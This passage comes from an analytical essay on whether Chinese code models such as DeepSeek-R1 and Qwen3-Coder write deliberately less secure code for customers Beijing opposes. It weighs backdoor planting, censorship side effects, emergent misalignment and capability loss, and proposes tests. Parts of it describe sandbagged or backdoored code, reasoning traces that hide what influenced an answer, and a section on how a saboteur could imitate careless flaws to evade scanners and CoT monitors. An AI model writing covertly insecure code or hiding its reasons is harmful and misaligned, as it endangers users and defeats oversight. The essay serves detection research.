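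None of these bugs depended on who the customer was, but a serving fault could still create a false difference between customers if it occurred while researchers were testing one of them. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again. A team that sent all its prompts for a federal agency in one batch and its neutral prompts in another could have seen a false difference between the two. Sending the prompts in random order would prevent this.

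The risk is greatest for tests that used online services, as at least some of Booz Allen's did. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's weights itself, so only its own set-up could have gone wrong. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it used a quantised copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. Quantisation can lower quality, but it should do so for every customer. It could explain the Tibetan gap only if it lowered quality more when a prompt contained a sensitive name, and there is no evidence of that.

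### Neutral customers and other countries' models

If politics is incidental, an equally long and equally strange phrase with no political meaning should do as much harm as "based in Tibet".

CrowdStrike's prompts mentioning an industrial control system are the best evidence that a neutral phrase can affect code security. If the September and November figures come from the same runs, that phrase raised the vulnerability rate almost as much as mentioning Tibet did. The Washington Post passage that Slashdot quotes describes control systems as the riskiest type of request, which makes it more likely that the September figure is for them. Because the coding tasks themselves were the same, the increase is less likely to reflect control-system code being harder to write safely.

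Other comparisons support the political explanation. "Based in the USA" is as long as "based in Tibet", yet it went with the most secure code, so the extra words alone can't explain the drop in security. Tibet could still be more distracting, because it is a stranger thing to find in a coding prompt than the USA. The neutral customers in the three companies' studies don't rule this out, because a football fan club and a local restaurant are ordinary. A better match for "run by Uyghurs" would be "run by the Amish", which is just as unexpected but not politically sensitive in China.

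Hirundo came closest to a fair comparison, because the American and Chinese defence contractors it used are about equally unusual in a prompt. Distraction would affect the code for both equally, so if the gap Hirundo found is real, the model must have reacted to the country.

Distraction and serving faults should also make code fail more often, since there is no reason for either to affect only security. Kroiz and Singh found that the triggers left DeepSeek-R1's general coding ability unchanged, but they also found no drop in security, so their result doesn't show whether ordinary correctness falls when security does. Imitation and pressure for convenience need not make code fail more often. In the experiments on those two causes, the code often kept working as it became less secure.

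The ordinary explanation also implies that models from every country should show the effect. Booz Allen's results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for the US government, although simple distraction should have made its code less secure. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score in the whole test. A mixture of gains and losses isn't surprising in itself, since meaningless text raised one Gemini model's accuracy by 8.5 points on one benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But Qwen3-Coder's 130% increase is hard to attribute to that kind of instability, at least if it rests on a reasonable number of programs.

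Censorship training could also lead to flaws by distracting the model. A model might treat a name as relevant to a request because it has learned that the name is sensitive. DeepSeek-R1 could then spend its reasoning on whether it may help a Tibetan bank and omit input checks from the payment page, even if it had no tendency to hold back or do harm. The flaws would be ordinary mistakes, although censorship training would still be their original cause.

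## What the pattern of flaws can show

Every explanation except the view that there is no effect predicts that some customers will get worse code. The explanations differ on which customers get it, what the flaws look like, and whether the programs have other problems too. The three companies have published information on most of these points, but often only a single example when a count would be more useful.

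### Which customers get the worst code

DeepSeek-R1's highest published vulnerability rate, 42.1%, is for control systems run by the Islamic State. It's hard to see why Chinese intelligence would care more about the Islamic State's software than about Taiwan's, though a saboteur might have targeted the group because China bans it, as Tom's Hardware points out. According to the Washington Post article that Slashdot quotes, requests for Taiwan, Tibet and Falun Gong were only "somewhat more apt" to result in poor code. The most secure code went to Americans, who are among Beijing's main rivals.

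A ranking by general disapproval fits this order better. Almost all the text about the Islamic State in a model's training data is hostile, in Chinese or in English, and developers everywhere train their models to avoid helping it. Hostile writing about Falun Gong or Tibetans comes mostly from Chinese official sources, and there is plenty of favourable writing about the United States. Tom's Hardware mentions another possible reason for the good code for American requests: DeepSeek was trying harder to win American customers. The difference would then be intentional, but its purpose would be to attract customers rather than to sabotage anyone's code.

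Disapproval could make code worse through reluctance or hostility, and refusal rates help a little to distinguish the two. According to the Post, DeepSeek-R1 flatly refused requests only when they were for the Islamic State or Falun Gong. If a tendency to refuse causes the flaws, Falun Gong's vulnerability rate should be much closer to the Islamic State's than to Tibet's, but the Post groups it with Tibet and Taiwan.

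The Tibet result is also hard to explain by reluctance. Reluctance would have to weaken about one program in five to produce the Tibetan gap. A tendency to refuse that was so strong so often should have led to some outright refusals over hundreds of runs. Both points favour hostility, but only weakly, because Falun Gong's rate is unpublished and "somewhat" could cover a wide range.

A Slashdot commenter suggested a variant in which the model has read so much condemnation of these groups that it concludes the user wants something bad, and obliges. But a model obliging the Islamic State in this way would presumably write software that harms other people. It would have no reason to let outsiders into the group's own control system.

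Researchers could use Western models to test the role of disapproval, but CrowdStrike told the Post that these models won't help with Islamic State projects, so there may be no programs to grade. Another Slashdot commenter wondered how Western models would treat Scientology. That would be a better test, because a lot of English writing about Scientology is hostile, but a model has little reason to refuse to build a website for it.

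Hirundo's results for Qwen3-Coder point the other way. The model wrote more hackable applications for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one, and leakier ones for a Hong Kong democracy group. General disapproval can't easily explain this, because mainly Beijing objects to these customers. The gap between the contractors probably arose because the American one got unusually insecure code, not because the Chinese one got unusually secure code. According to Luria, when Hirundo added a security instruction, the American contractor's code was also worse than the neutral customers' code.

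The pattern of flaws in Qwen3-Coder's code therefore fits a list of Beijing's opponents, while the pattern in DeepSeek-R1's code fits general disapproval. The two models come from different companies, so their flaws may have different causes. Qwen3-Coder may have absorbed more of the official Chinese view of America, or someone may have planted flaws in one model and not the other. A single state plan explains both results less well, since it should have led to similar targets for both models.

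Booz Allen's tests could have helped clear this up, because the customers in its prompts included a Chinese government agency and an organisation affiliated with the Islamic State, which the appendix labels a "designated-terror control". If a model wrote insecure code for the Islamic State affiliate as well as for Taiwanese activists, it would not be singling out Beijing's enemies. The published findings don't include a vulnerability score for either the affiliate or the agency.

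### Exploitable code and sloppy code

A model committing sabotage needs to write programs that run but that an attacker can break into. A reluctant or distracted model should make mistakes of all kinds, including some that stop the program from working.

CrowdStrike's PayPal example, which wasn't valid PHP, looks more like a side effect than sabotage. A saboteur wouldn't want to give the programmer a reason to read the code closely, and a syntax error does that. The code could still serve a saboteur, though, because the programmer might fix the syntax and leave the hard-coded secrets in place.

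The web application for Uyghurs is harder to classify. It worked, and the version CrowdStrike displayed hashed its passwords properly, yet anyone could open the admin panel without logging in. Code that works but lets attackers in is what we would expect if the flaw were planted. However, this flaw is so obvious that the owner could find it by typing in the panel's address. It also looks like the kind of omission a model makes when given a large task. CrowdStrike itself warns against expecting a whole application without flaws on the first attempt.

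Even a clear case of working but insecure code would be weak evidence of sabotage, because models from every country often write it. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a test of four recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 200 tasks. Each model solved at least 83% of the tasks, but no more than 36% of its answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to bring out. So at least 47% of each model's answers worked but had the flaw. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but says it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions.

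Knowing whether the same flaw keeps coming back would be more informative. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes what planted flaws look like in research models. In its example, a programmer is building a web page in Python. An ordinary model suggests a standard function that makes visitors' text safe to display, and the poisoned model suggests a similar one that doesn't. Both suggestions are valid code and suit the task. File and variable names change from one program to the next, but the vulnerable structure stays the same.

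CodeScan, a scanner built by Yan and colleagues, looks for such repetition. It adds a candidate word or symbol to each of many harmless prompts, gives them to the model, and checks whether the continuations share a structure. Another language model then checks whether that structure is vulnerable. The scanner works without being given the trigger, and it correctly classified more than 97% of 117 models. But the user has to specify which type of flaw to look for, and the models tested were far smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

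The same idea works without special software. A couple of security engineers could read CrowdStrike's 68 or so flawed programs for the Tibetan control system in a few days. Planting would look much more likely if one vulnerable structure accounted for most of the increase over the plain prompt, and less likely if the programs simply contained more of the usual mixture of mistakes. The comparison with the plain prompt matters because ordinary code is repetitive too, and Yan and colleagues found that an older scanner often mistook common idioms for planted ones.

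The published examples mostly show a mixture of flaws. The PayPal program had three different problems, and password hashing went wrong in only some of the Uyghur applications. The leak Hirundo reported recurs, but it was also common in code for neutral customers, so the model seems to have made its usual mistake more often for the Hong Kong group.

Comments in the code could provide another clue. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that models sometimes add a warning to their own insecure code, such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" A saboteur would want the model to leave out such warnings, but a model that was just careless would have no particular reason to omit them. Researchers could count these warnings with and without the trigger.

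### How well hidden were Booz Allen's flaws?

Booz Allen's main report calls the flaws in the Chinese models' code "highly obfuscated". In programming, obfuscation usually means disguising what code does, for example by scrambling names or encoding text. If the models had done this more often for American customers, that would be the best evidence of sabotage in the three studies.

There is little evidence for the description. According to the appendix, standard security scanners missed the flaws, which "passed standard code review but failed under security testing". The appendix doesn't identify the scanners or the code reviewers, give the share of flaws the scanners missed, or include an example of a disguised flaw.

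A scanner can miss a flaw that nobody has hidden. Semgrep missed flaws in nearly all of Hirundo's hackable applications, including many for neutral customers. Most of those flaws are more accurately described as "hard for scanners to detect" than as "obfuscated", which implies that someone or something hid them.

The flaws in MiniMax M2.5's missile software, the only bad code that Booz Allen describes in any detail, weren't hidden. Semgrep flagged problems in the code, and a Python program normally stops with an error when it tries to load a library that doesn't exist. An attacker might publish malicious software under the missing library's name, but such mistakes are easy to notice. The system prompt was also generic, so the example is weak evidence about the code that the models wrote for a federal agency.

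Booz Allen could support its description by reporting what share of the flaws its scanners missed when the prompt mentioned the federal agency and when it didn't. If the scanners missed nine in ten in both cases, the flaws would be hard to detect, but no harder in code written for the American government than in code written for anyone else.

### Does ordinary correctness fall too?

To tell planting from distraction, researchers need to test the same programs for both security and ordinary correctness.

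*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) did this with random typing errors instead of customers' names. It used a benchmark called CWEval, which tests whether each program works and whether it contains a particular flaw. One of the models was the same compact Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo tested. With the original prompts, 88% of its Python programs worked, but only 56% both worked and were secure.

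The researchers then changed one character, three characters or one token at a time. On balance, across the three models they tested, these changes made the code less likely to work and less likely to be both working and secure. Qwen3-Coder was the least affected. If a customer's name disrupts the model in a similar way, we should expect more broken programs along with more vulnerable ones.

However, small changes sometimes affected security alone. In one case, the researchers asked an older DeepSeek coding model to write a function that unpacks an archive. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the instructions, the model left out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. An isolated drop in security can therefore happen without a political cause or anyone intending it. Only an average over many tasks can show whether a trigger affects security but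 not correctness.

None of the published studies provides that average. CrowdStrike graded only security, and Kroiz and Singh saw no change in either. Hirundo left out BaxBench's full test of whether an application works. Even a low pass rate would be informative if Hirundo compared it between customers.

Grading code only on security can also be misleading. Sternfeld and colleagues point out that code can count as secure because it leaves out the feature that would have contained the flaw. If a trigger makes a model write less complete programs, some of them may look safer, and the published gap could be smaller than the real one.

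CWEval would avoid this problem. Researchers could add "for a financial institution based in Tibet" to the system prompt and run the whole benchmark. They could also turn off random sampling, as Sternfeld and colleagues did. With sampling off, repeated runs gave the same result in all but 2 of 324 cases, so almost any difference in results between two prompts comes from the prompts themselves.

### A switch or a slope

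A backdoor is normally either triggered or not, while reluctance and hostility can vary in strength. DeepSeek-R1's published rates of insecure code seem to fit gradual variation better, rising from 22.8% for a control system with no named customer to 27.2% for one in Tibet and 42.1% for one run by the Islamic State. But there are only three data points, and the first two may come from different sets of runs. Several backdoor triggers that work with different probabilities could also produce these averages.

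CrowdStrike's judge scored each program from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The distribution of those scores would be more revealing than the averages, because a backdoor and a general loss of care could each add eight percentage points to the vulnerability rate. A backdoor that fired in a tenth of the programs would push about 25 out of 250 towards the worst scores without affecting the rest. A general loss of care would raise scores slightly throughout, turning many 2s into 3s.

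Booz Allen observed that the same model, given the same prompt, can refuse on one run and write "sandbagged code" on another. It also reports that Taiwanese independence and Hong Kong's democracy movement set off the strongest refusals "or resulted in noticeably more vulnerable code". Both observations suggest a tendency that varies in strength, with refusal at one end and poor code somewhere in the middle. But Booz Allen doesn't give rates for either.

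Researchers could test this directly by varying the wording of the trigger. They could ask for the same software for a bank in Lhasa (the capital of Tibet), a bank in Tibet, a local government office in Tibet and a Tibetan independence group. A backdoor that responds to the word "Tibet" should affect the last three about equally, even though the government office is on Beijing's side. If the cause is sensitivity, the independence group should get clearly the worst code. If the cause is hostility to Beijing's opponents, the same should be true, and the government office should get normal code.

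### Models from other developers

Flaws caused by ordinary distraction should appear in models from unconnected developers, whereas flaws caused by Chinese rules or Chinese sabotage should appear only in Chinese models and models trained on their answers.

American models do pick up irrelevant details. When Gupta and colleagues described the programmer, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the programmer's nationality in 70% of its reasoning but only 17% of its answers. So a model can take an irrelevant detail into account without showing it in the finished work.

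There is much less to compare for the customers at the centre of this debate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote safer code for the American government, which suggests that the effect isn't universal, but this result covers only one American model and one customer.

### The predictions side by side

In this table, "confirmed" means only that published results agree with the prediction. Those results often cover just one example or one model, and more than one explanation may predict them.

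| Explanation | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | A repeat of the experiment finds no gap | Confirmed for DeepSeek-R1 in one small study; untested for Qwen3-Coder |
| No effect | The gap disappears when real attacks replace a judge | Contradicted for Qwen3-Coder; untested for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Deliberate planting | Beijing's particular opponents get the worst code | Contradicted for DeepSeek-R1; confirmed for Qwen3-Coder |
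| Deliberate planting | Programs run but have exploitable holes | Contradicted by the PayPal example; confirmed by the Uyghur application |
| Deliberate planting | One or two flaws account for most of the increase | Untested |
| Side effect of censorship and refusal training | Customers the model often refuses get the worst code | Confirmed for the Islamic State; untested for Falun Gong |
| Side effect of censorship and refusal training | Customers with no link to a censored topic get normal code | Contradicted for Qwen3-Coder's American customers |
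| Emergent misalignment | Groups that most writing condemns get the worst code | Confirmed for DeepSeek-R1; contradicted for Qwen3-Coder unless it learned Beijing's view |
| Emergent misalignment | The trigger also brings out harmful answers unrelated to code | Untested |
| Capability loss | Ordinary correctness falls along with security | Untested |
| Capability loss | Odd but uncontroversial names do as much damage | Untested |
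| Capability loss | Models from every country get worse | Contradicted by Claude Opus 4.6 |

Every explanation either conflicts with some of the evidence or has a gap in its support. Planting and emergent misalignment each fit one of the two models better than the other, and capability loss has hardly been tested. Several of the untested predictions could be tested just by looking more closely at programs the companies already have.

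### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is a way to combine evidence that points in different directions. It starts with the prior odds, or how likely one hypothesis seemed compared with another before the evidence came in. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis and a ratio below 1 favours the second.

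Assuming the gaps are real, one hypothesis is that the Chinese state had several developers plant flaws aimed at its opponents. Another is that nobody planted any. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

Start with prior odds of 1 to 9, which is a 10% chance of a state campaign if these are the only two possibilities. Then take one observation from each company:

- In CrowdStrike's tests, the Islamic State got the worst code and Americans got the best. Suppose the probability of this order is 0.1 if there was a campaign and 0.4 if there wasn't. The ratio is 1/4.
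- In Hirundo's tests, an American defence contractor got worse code than a Chinese one. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 3.
- In Booz Allen's tests, Kimi's code was no worse for the American government. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio is 1/2.

The posterior odds, which take the evidence into account, are

1/9 × 1/4 × 3 × 1/2 = 1/24.

That is 1 to 24, or a probability of 4%. The next table shows how the result changes when one number changes.

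| Change | Posterior odds | Probability of a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 24 | 4% |
| Prior odds of 1 to 1 | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| Ratio of 1 for CrowdStrike's result | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Ratio of 1 for Hirundo's result | 1 to 72 | 1.4% |

The prior makes the largest difference here. Someone who already thought a campaign was as likely as not would still put its probability above one in four. Using a ratio of 1 means ignoring the observation. That might be reasonable for CrowdStrike's result if refusals distorted the Islamic State figure, or for Hirundo's because the company picked a task with a large gap.

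The evidence against a broad campaign is weak evidence against sabotage by one company. If the claim is only that Alibaba planted flaws in Qwen3-Coder, the results for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi hardly bear on it. Hirundo's ratio alone would then raise prior odds of 1 to 9 (10%) to 1 to 3 (25%).

It would be tempting to add more observations from CrowdStrike. DeepSeek-R1 refused many requests for Falun Gong, some of its code didn't run, and its flaws were varied. If each had a ratio of 1/2, multiplying by all three would reduce the odds of a campaign from 1 to 24 to 1 to 192, which is about 0.5%. This would be a mistake, because multiplying ratios in this way assumes that the observations are independent under each hypothesis. For two observations from the same study, the correct calculation is

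P(A and B | H) / P(A and B | not H) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H)],

where H is the hypothesis of a campaign. The second ratio asks how surprising B is once we already know A. If a model writes sloppy code that sometimes doesn't run, it will probably have varied flaws too, whoever or whatever made it sloppy. The second observation then adds very little, and its ratio should be close to 1.

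Observations from one study also share its mistakes. If CrowdStrike's judge was influenced by the customers' names, every comparison that relied on it would have related errors. Even in separate studies, a single quirk of Qwen3-Coder could have produced both Booz Allen's 130% increase and Hirundo's gap, since both concern that model and American customers. The second result makes it more likely that the quirk is real, but it isn't a second piece of evidence that someone planted it.

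### What a saboteur could imitate

These ratios are based on a saboteur who wants efficient, reliable attacks. A more patient saboteur could copy the mistakes models already make, using training examples that leave out a permission check in one program, use weak hashing in another and include some code that doesn't run. The saboteur might also add a few unrelated targets, such as the Islamic State, to make the pattern look accidental.

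This would make the sabotage less useful, since broken programs offer no way in and varied flaws are harder to exploit at scale. But it would help the saboteur evade the tests described here. Yan and colleagues note that some planted flaws already get past Semgrep, other scanners, language models and human reviewers. CodeScan looks for a recurring vulnerable structure, so a saboteur who varied the flaws enough might evade it too.

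If a saboteur imitated careless mistakes perfectly, every observation of the code would be equally likely with or without sabotage. Every likelihood ratio would be 1, so examining more programs wouldn't change the odds of sabotage. Patterns in the output can therefore be evidence against clumsy or efficient sabotage, but they can't rule out a saboteur that limits itself to flaws that look careless.

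## What the model's insides and training history can show

Different explanations, such as careful sabotage and ordinary carelessness, could predict the same flaws in code, but other evidence can sometimes tell them apart. Some models show their reasoning, open weights let outsiders measure and alter what happens inside a model, and people at the developer know what went into its training.

### Reasoning traces

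Suppose DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, contained the sentence "The customer is Tibetan, so I'll leave out the input check", and the program lacked that check. This would be strong evidence that the model represented the missing check as a flaw, and capability loss would be a poor explanation for the omission.

The sentence would probably have affected the code too, because what a model writes in its trace influences its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the traces of three models to steer them away from something they otherwise included in over 99% of responses. The more extreme hints lowered the rate to about 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and below 15% for two Qwen models.

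But even if the model wrote that it intended to produce insecure code, that would reveal little about what DeepSeek's staff intended. A hostile reason would fit emergent misalignment, and a worry about policy would fit refusal training, but someone who wanted to plant flaws could also have trained the model on examples that gave either reason.

No public reasoning excerpt mentions a plan to weaken code. The excerpts from CrowdStrike and Booz Allen show models reasoning about their rules. However, CrowdStrike describes traces only for requests that R1 refused, and only part of the reasoning is visible for Qwen3-Coder, which had the largest gap in Booz Allen's tests.

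A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a factor is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence, because models often leave out what influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, another model judged whether the first had acknowledged the hint in its trace. Acknowledgment rates across the models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in an earlier study that used less explicit hints.

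The final answer is even less informative than the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of cases, the model mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. A programmer who sees only the finished code and the model's description of it would miss most of these mentions.

A customer's name is also less conspicuous than a hint that gives away an answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied a closer parallel in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose between ten diagnoses for thyroid patients, and compared its answers with and without the sentence that gave the patient's sex. In the cases where this sentence clearly mattered, it influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, but the model almost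 never gave it as a reason in its traces. The model couldn't have reached these diagnoses without its reasoning, so the traces weren't just justifications for answers it had already chosen.

The 19% comes from a simple formula that also works for code. Let *p*₁ be the vulnerability rate with a trigger and *p*₀ the rate without one. If the gap is real, the trigger must have influenced at least this share of the flawed programs:

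(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (27.2 − 19) / 27.2 ≈ 0.30

for the Tibetan control system. That is about 20 of the 68 flawed programs. If R1 acknowledged Tibet's influence as often as it acknowledged hints in Young's tests, about 15 traces would mention it. If R1 were as silent as Qwen3-8B was about the patient's sex, there would be none. Fifteen admissions would reveal a lot about how the trigger works, whereas none would leave every explanation standing.

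Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning traces are more reliable when a hidden influence requires several steps of reasoning. Designing a subtle flaw probably requires them, but leaving out a login check doesn't. A trace that shows no hidden influence is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate sabotage by the model than against a habit of leaving things out.

Researchers can also test what information a model has without relying on its trace. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models that often gave false answers about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. When prompted to classify their own answers as true or false, the models could identify the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model.

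The same approach would work for code. Researchers could remove the customer's name from an insecure program, show the program to the same model in a new conversation, and ask for flaws. If the model missed them, it might lack the knowledge to avoid them. If it found them, it could have written safer code, but it might not have noticed the problem while writing, just as people catch their own mistakes on a second reading.

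A probe could help with that last possibility. Researchers would train it to distinguish secure from insecure code written for neutral customers, then apply it while the model writes for a Tibetan bank. If the probe clearly detected insecure code, that would suggest that the model represents the flaw while writing it, but it wouldn't show why the model writes the flaw anyway.

### Comparing stages of training

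Another approach is to find out when the behaviour entered the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a way to find topics that a model treats unusually, without knowing in advance what to look for. It has three steps:

1. Choose a trusted model to compare with the suspect one.
2. Train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
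3. Give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations differ.

The trusted model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests, but its training doesn't include the rare ones that set off a hidden behaviour. A large difference between the two models therefore points to something the ordinary prompts didn't reveal. Prompts close to a trigger also produce a large difference, so an investigator doesn't have to guess the exact words.

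Haselhorst and colleagues compared the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B with the version that Alibaba had trained further to be an assistant. Of 518 groups of prompts, the one on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out the most, with a difference 5.0 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The same group didn't stand out in a comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 2, so turning a pretrained model into an assistant doesn't always have this effect. An older DeepSeek model showed a much weaker signal, between 0.9 and 1.8 standard deviations depending on the measure.

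This is good evidence that Alibaba's later training made these topics special inside Qwen2.5. But Haselhorst and colleagues decline to conclude that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because their comparison can't distinguish a deliberate change from any other effect of later training. Even a deliberate change might be censorship, which Chinese rules require, rather than sabotage. The experiment didn't involve code security.

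Researchers could also compare code from different training stages. DeepSeek has released the weights of V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1, and of R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems without first learning from example answers. If V3-Base already wrote worse code for Tibetans, the cause would probably be in the pretraining data, such as weak code or hostile articles. If the gap appeared only in R1, refusal training would be a better explanation.

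Deliberate planting is harder to trace to one stage of training. An outsider could poison the public data used for pretraining, while a developer would probably add flawed examples later. So a gap that first appears in R1 fits either deliberate planting or an accident of censorship training. Testing the pretrained model is also difficult because it doesn't reliably follow a system prompt. Researchers would have to mention the customer somewhere more natural, such as a comment at the top of the file.

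### Removing the political training

Hirundo tried to remove the behaviour from Qwen3-Coder by "behavioral unlearning", further training that makes a model forget one behaviour while keeping its other abilities. On Hirundo's own test of 500 political questions, the original model gave censored or slanted answers 46.6% of the time and the altered one 4.0%. Hirundo then repeated the coding experiment, and none of the three published gaps was still statistically significant.

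Hirundo had run the original weights itself and changed only the customer, so any real gap had to come from the weights, even without the unlearning result that Luria says proves it. The unlearning result adds evidence that the gap depends on whatever the unlearning changed, which presumably includes the model's political training.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gap can lose statistical significance without changing much. The gap between the American and Chinese defence contractors was 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.9. If the altered model's gap has a similar standard error, the standard error of the *change* is

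√(4.9² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.9 points.

Even if the gap fell to zero, the change would be only 1.6 standard errors, which chance would produce about 11% of the time. The ratio is almost the same for the other two gaps. Three such changes together would be much less likely to come from chance, with a combined z of about 2.8. But Hirundo had chosen a task with an unusually clear gap, so the gaps might well have shrunk in a fresh set of programs from the *original* model.

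*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that, according to Hirundo's appendix, the altered model still had one significant gap between the American contractor and neutral customers. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the altered model reacts to the type of organisation rather than the country. If so, some of the original gap may not have been political.

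Suppose the alteration really did close the political gaps. Three explanations would fit:

- **Side effect of refusal training:** the alteration removed the tendency to refuse, so nothing was left to spill over into the code.
- **Emergent misalignment:** it removed the hostile associations that brought out bad behaviour.
- **Deliberate planting:** it changed how the model represents Beijing's opponents, so the backdoor no longer recognised its trigger.

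Planting fits slightly less well than the other two explanations, because the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* survived further training. But that training didn't target the backdoor's trigger, whereas Hirundo's targeted the topics that would make up a political trigger.

The most important missing control is an alteration aimed at an unrelated topic. Hirundo could have used the same method and amount of training to make Qwen3-Coder forget its usual opinions about football. If the security gaps had closed then too, the cause would be retraining that disturbs a fragile effect, not the politics. Hirundo did check ten other coding tasks, where the altered model produced working applications and exploitable ones at close to the original rates. So the alteration didn't change its general ability much, but a small gap between customers could be easier to disturb than the ability to program.

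Outsiders also need to know what the unlearning involved. Schneier (2026), in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, called the research interesting and asked for more details on how Hirundo removed the bias.

#### Separating refusals from political views

Hirundo changed refusals and official opinions together. A more selective experiment would remove only the refusals, using abliteration. This technique deletes the refusal direction from the model's weights, and a little training usually follows to repair any damage. If the security gap closed, refusal training would probably be the cause. If the model stopped refusing but still wrote worse code for Hong Kong activists, hostility or planting would be more likely.

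Casademunt and colleagues have already used altered models of this kind, abliterated versions of two Qwen3 models, to test whether they would answer political questions more truthfully, but they didn't test code. Abliteration wasn't among the three methods that most reliably increased truthful answers, which suggests that a model can lose some of its refusals and still make false statements. Before testing code, researchers would have to check that abliteration had reduced refusals of political requests, because Frank found that political and safety refusals use almost unrelated directions in several models.

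An easier test would not require changing the model's weights. Casademunt and colleagues got more truthful answers by giving models questions as plain text to continue, without the markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. If the gap disappeared when a model continued a code file without these markers, the cause would be something it had learned about being an assistant.

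Versions of Qwen3.8-27B altered by other companies could help researchers repeat Hirundo's experiment independently. Interpretic AI has released one with its censorship removed by what it calls a "targeted weight edit". Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes another, trained to reinforce Western values, and provides both its weights and its training data. A team could measure the security gap in the original model and both altered versions. The two alterations have different aims, however, and a model trained to favour Western values might write safer code for Americans than for others, instead of equally safe code for everyone.

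### Models that learn from other models

CrowdStrike wrote that a Llama model trained on R1's answers often showed "even more extreme biases" than R1. It was describing its findings in general, so the difference may lie partly in refusals. If the gap in code security between contexts was also larger in the Llama model, that would favor some explanations over others.

If someone planted the flaws in R1 deliberately, a stronger effect in the smaller model is somewhat surprising. The smaller model could learn a backdoor from R1's answers only if some of them contained the planted flaws, and R1 would normally write those flaws only when a prompt contained a trigger. An ordinary set of training prompts would include few triggers, such as requests from Tibetan banks. However, DeepSeek trained the smaller model itself, so anyone there who had planted flaws in R1 could have added the same examples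 to the smaller model's training data.

A side effect of refusal training could pass more easily to the smaller model. The answers it learned from might contain enough evasions about sensitive topics to teach it to hold back, and Yadav and colleagues found that it gave more partial refusals than the original Llama in one test. A smaller model might also be worse at writing good code while deciding whether to help.

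Emergent misalignment explains the evidence less well. According to Casademunt and colleagues, the smaller model makes far fewer false political statements than R1, possibly because the original Llama was uncensored. If deceiving users about politics caused these models to write bad code, the effect should have been milder in the smaller model.

The capability-loss explanation doesn't depend on the model inheriting the behavior from R1. A weaker model may be easier to distract, or may know less about secure programming, so it could react more strongly to an odd customer. The no-effect explanation also predicts similar patterns in both models if the LLM judge made the same mistakes when grading them.

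Testing the original Llama with the same prompts would be the best way to tell whether R1 caused the effect. If mentioning Tibet also made the original model's code less secure, R1 can't be the whole cause. CrowdStrike may already have this result, because one of the two unnamed Western models it tested had 70 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, which matches the Llama that DeepSeek started from.

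Researchers could train one copy of Llama only on R1's ordinary coding answers, another only on its political answers, and a third on both. If the gap in code security appeared after training on political answers alone, that would be strong evidence that it is a side effect of political training. If it appeared only after training on coding answers that mentioned the triggers, the copy would be imitating R1's flawed code, and the experiment would not explain why R1 writes flawed code.

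Models also inherit bias through their weights when a company builds directly on a Chinese model. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports tests of models that decide which requests an AI system may handle. On a 100-point scale, Perplexity's model, built on Qwen, rated requests about China 16 points more deserving of restriction than comparable requests about other places. The difference for an OpenAI model was close to zero. The figures come from Hirundo, which was also releasing corrected versions of the models.

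Such results show that political restrictions can survive another company's training. They don't help explain why the code is less secure, because copying the weights would preserve a backdoor, a refusal habit or a hostile association equally well.

### Practising on models with known causes

Nobody knows how well any of these methods would work on DeepSeek-R1, since nobody knows the right answer. Researchers could find out by building models whose causes they do know. They would take one model that treats all customers alike and make three copies:

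- a copy trained to write flawed code for certain customers;
- a copy trained only to refuse and reshape answers about those customers' politics;
- a copy left unchanged.

A second team would investigate all three without knowing which was which. If the team couldn't tell the planted flaws from a side effect of censorship in this test, its verdict on R1 would deserve little trust.

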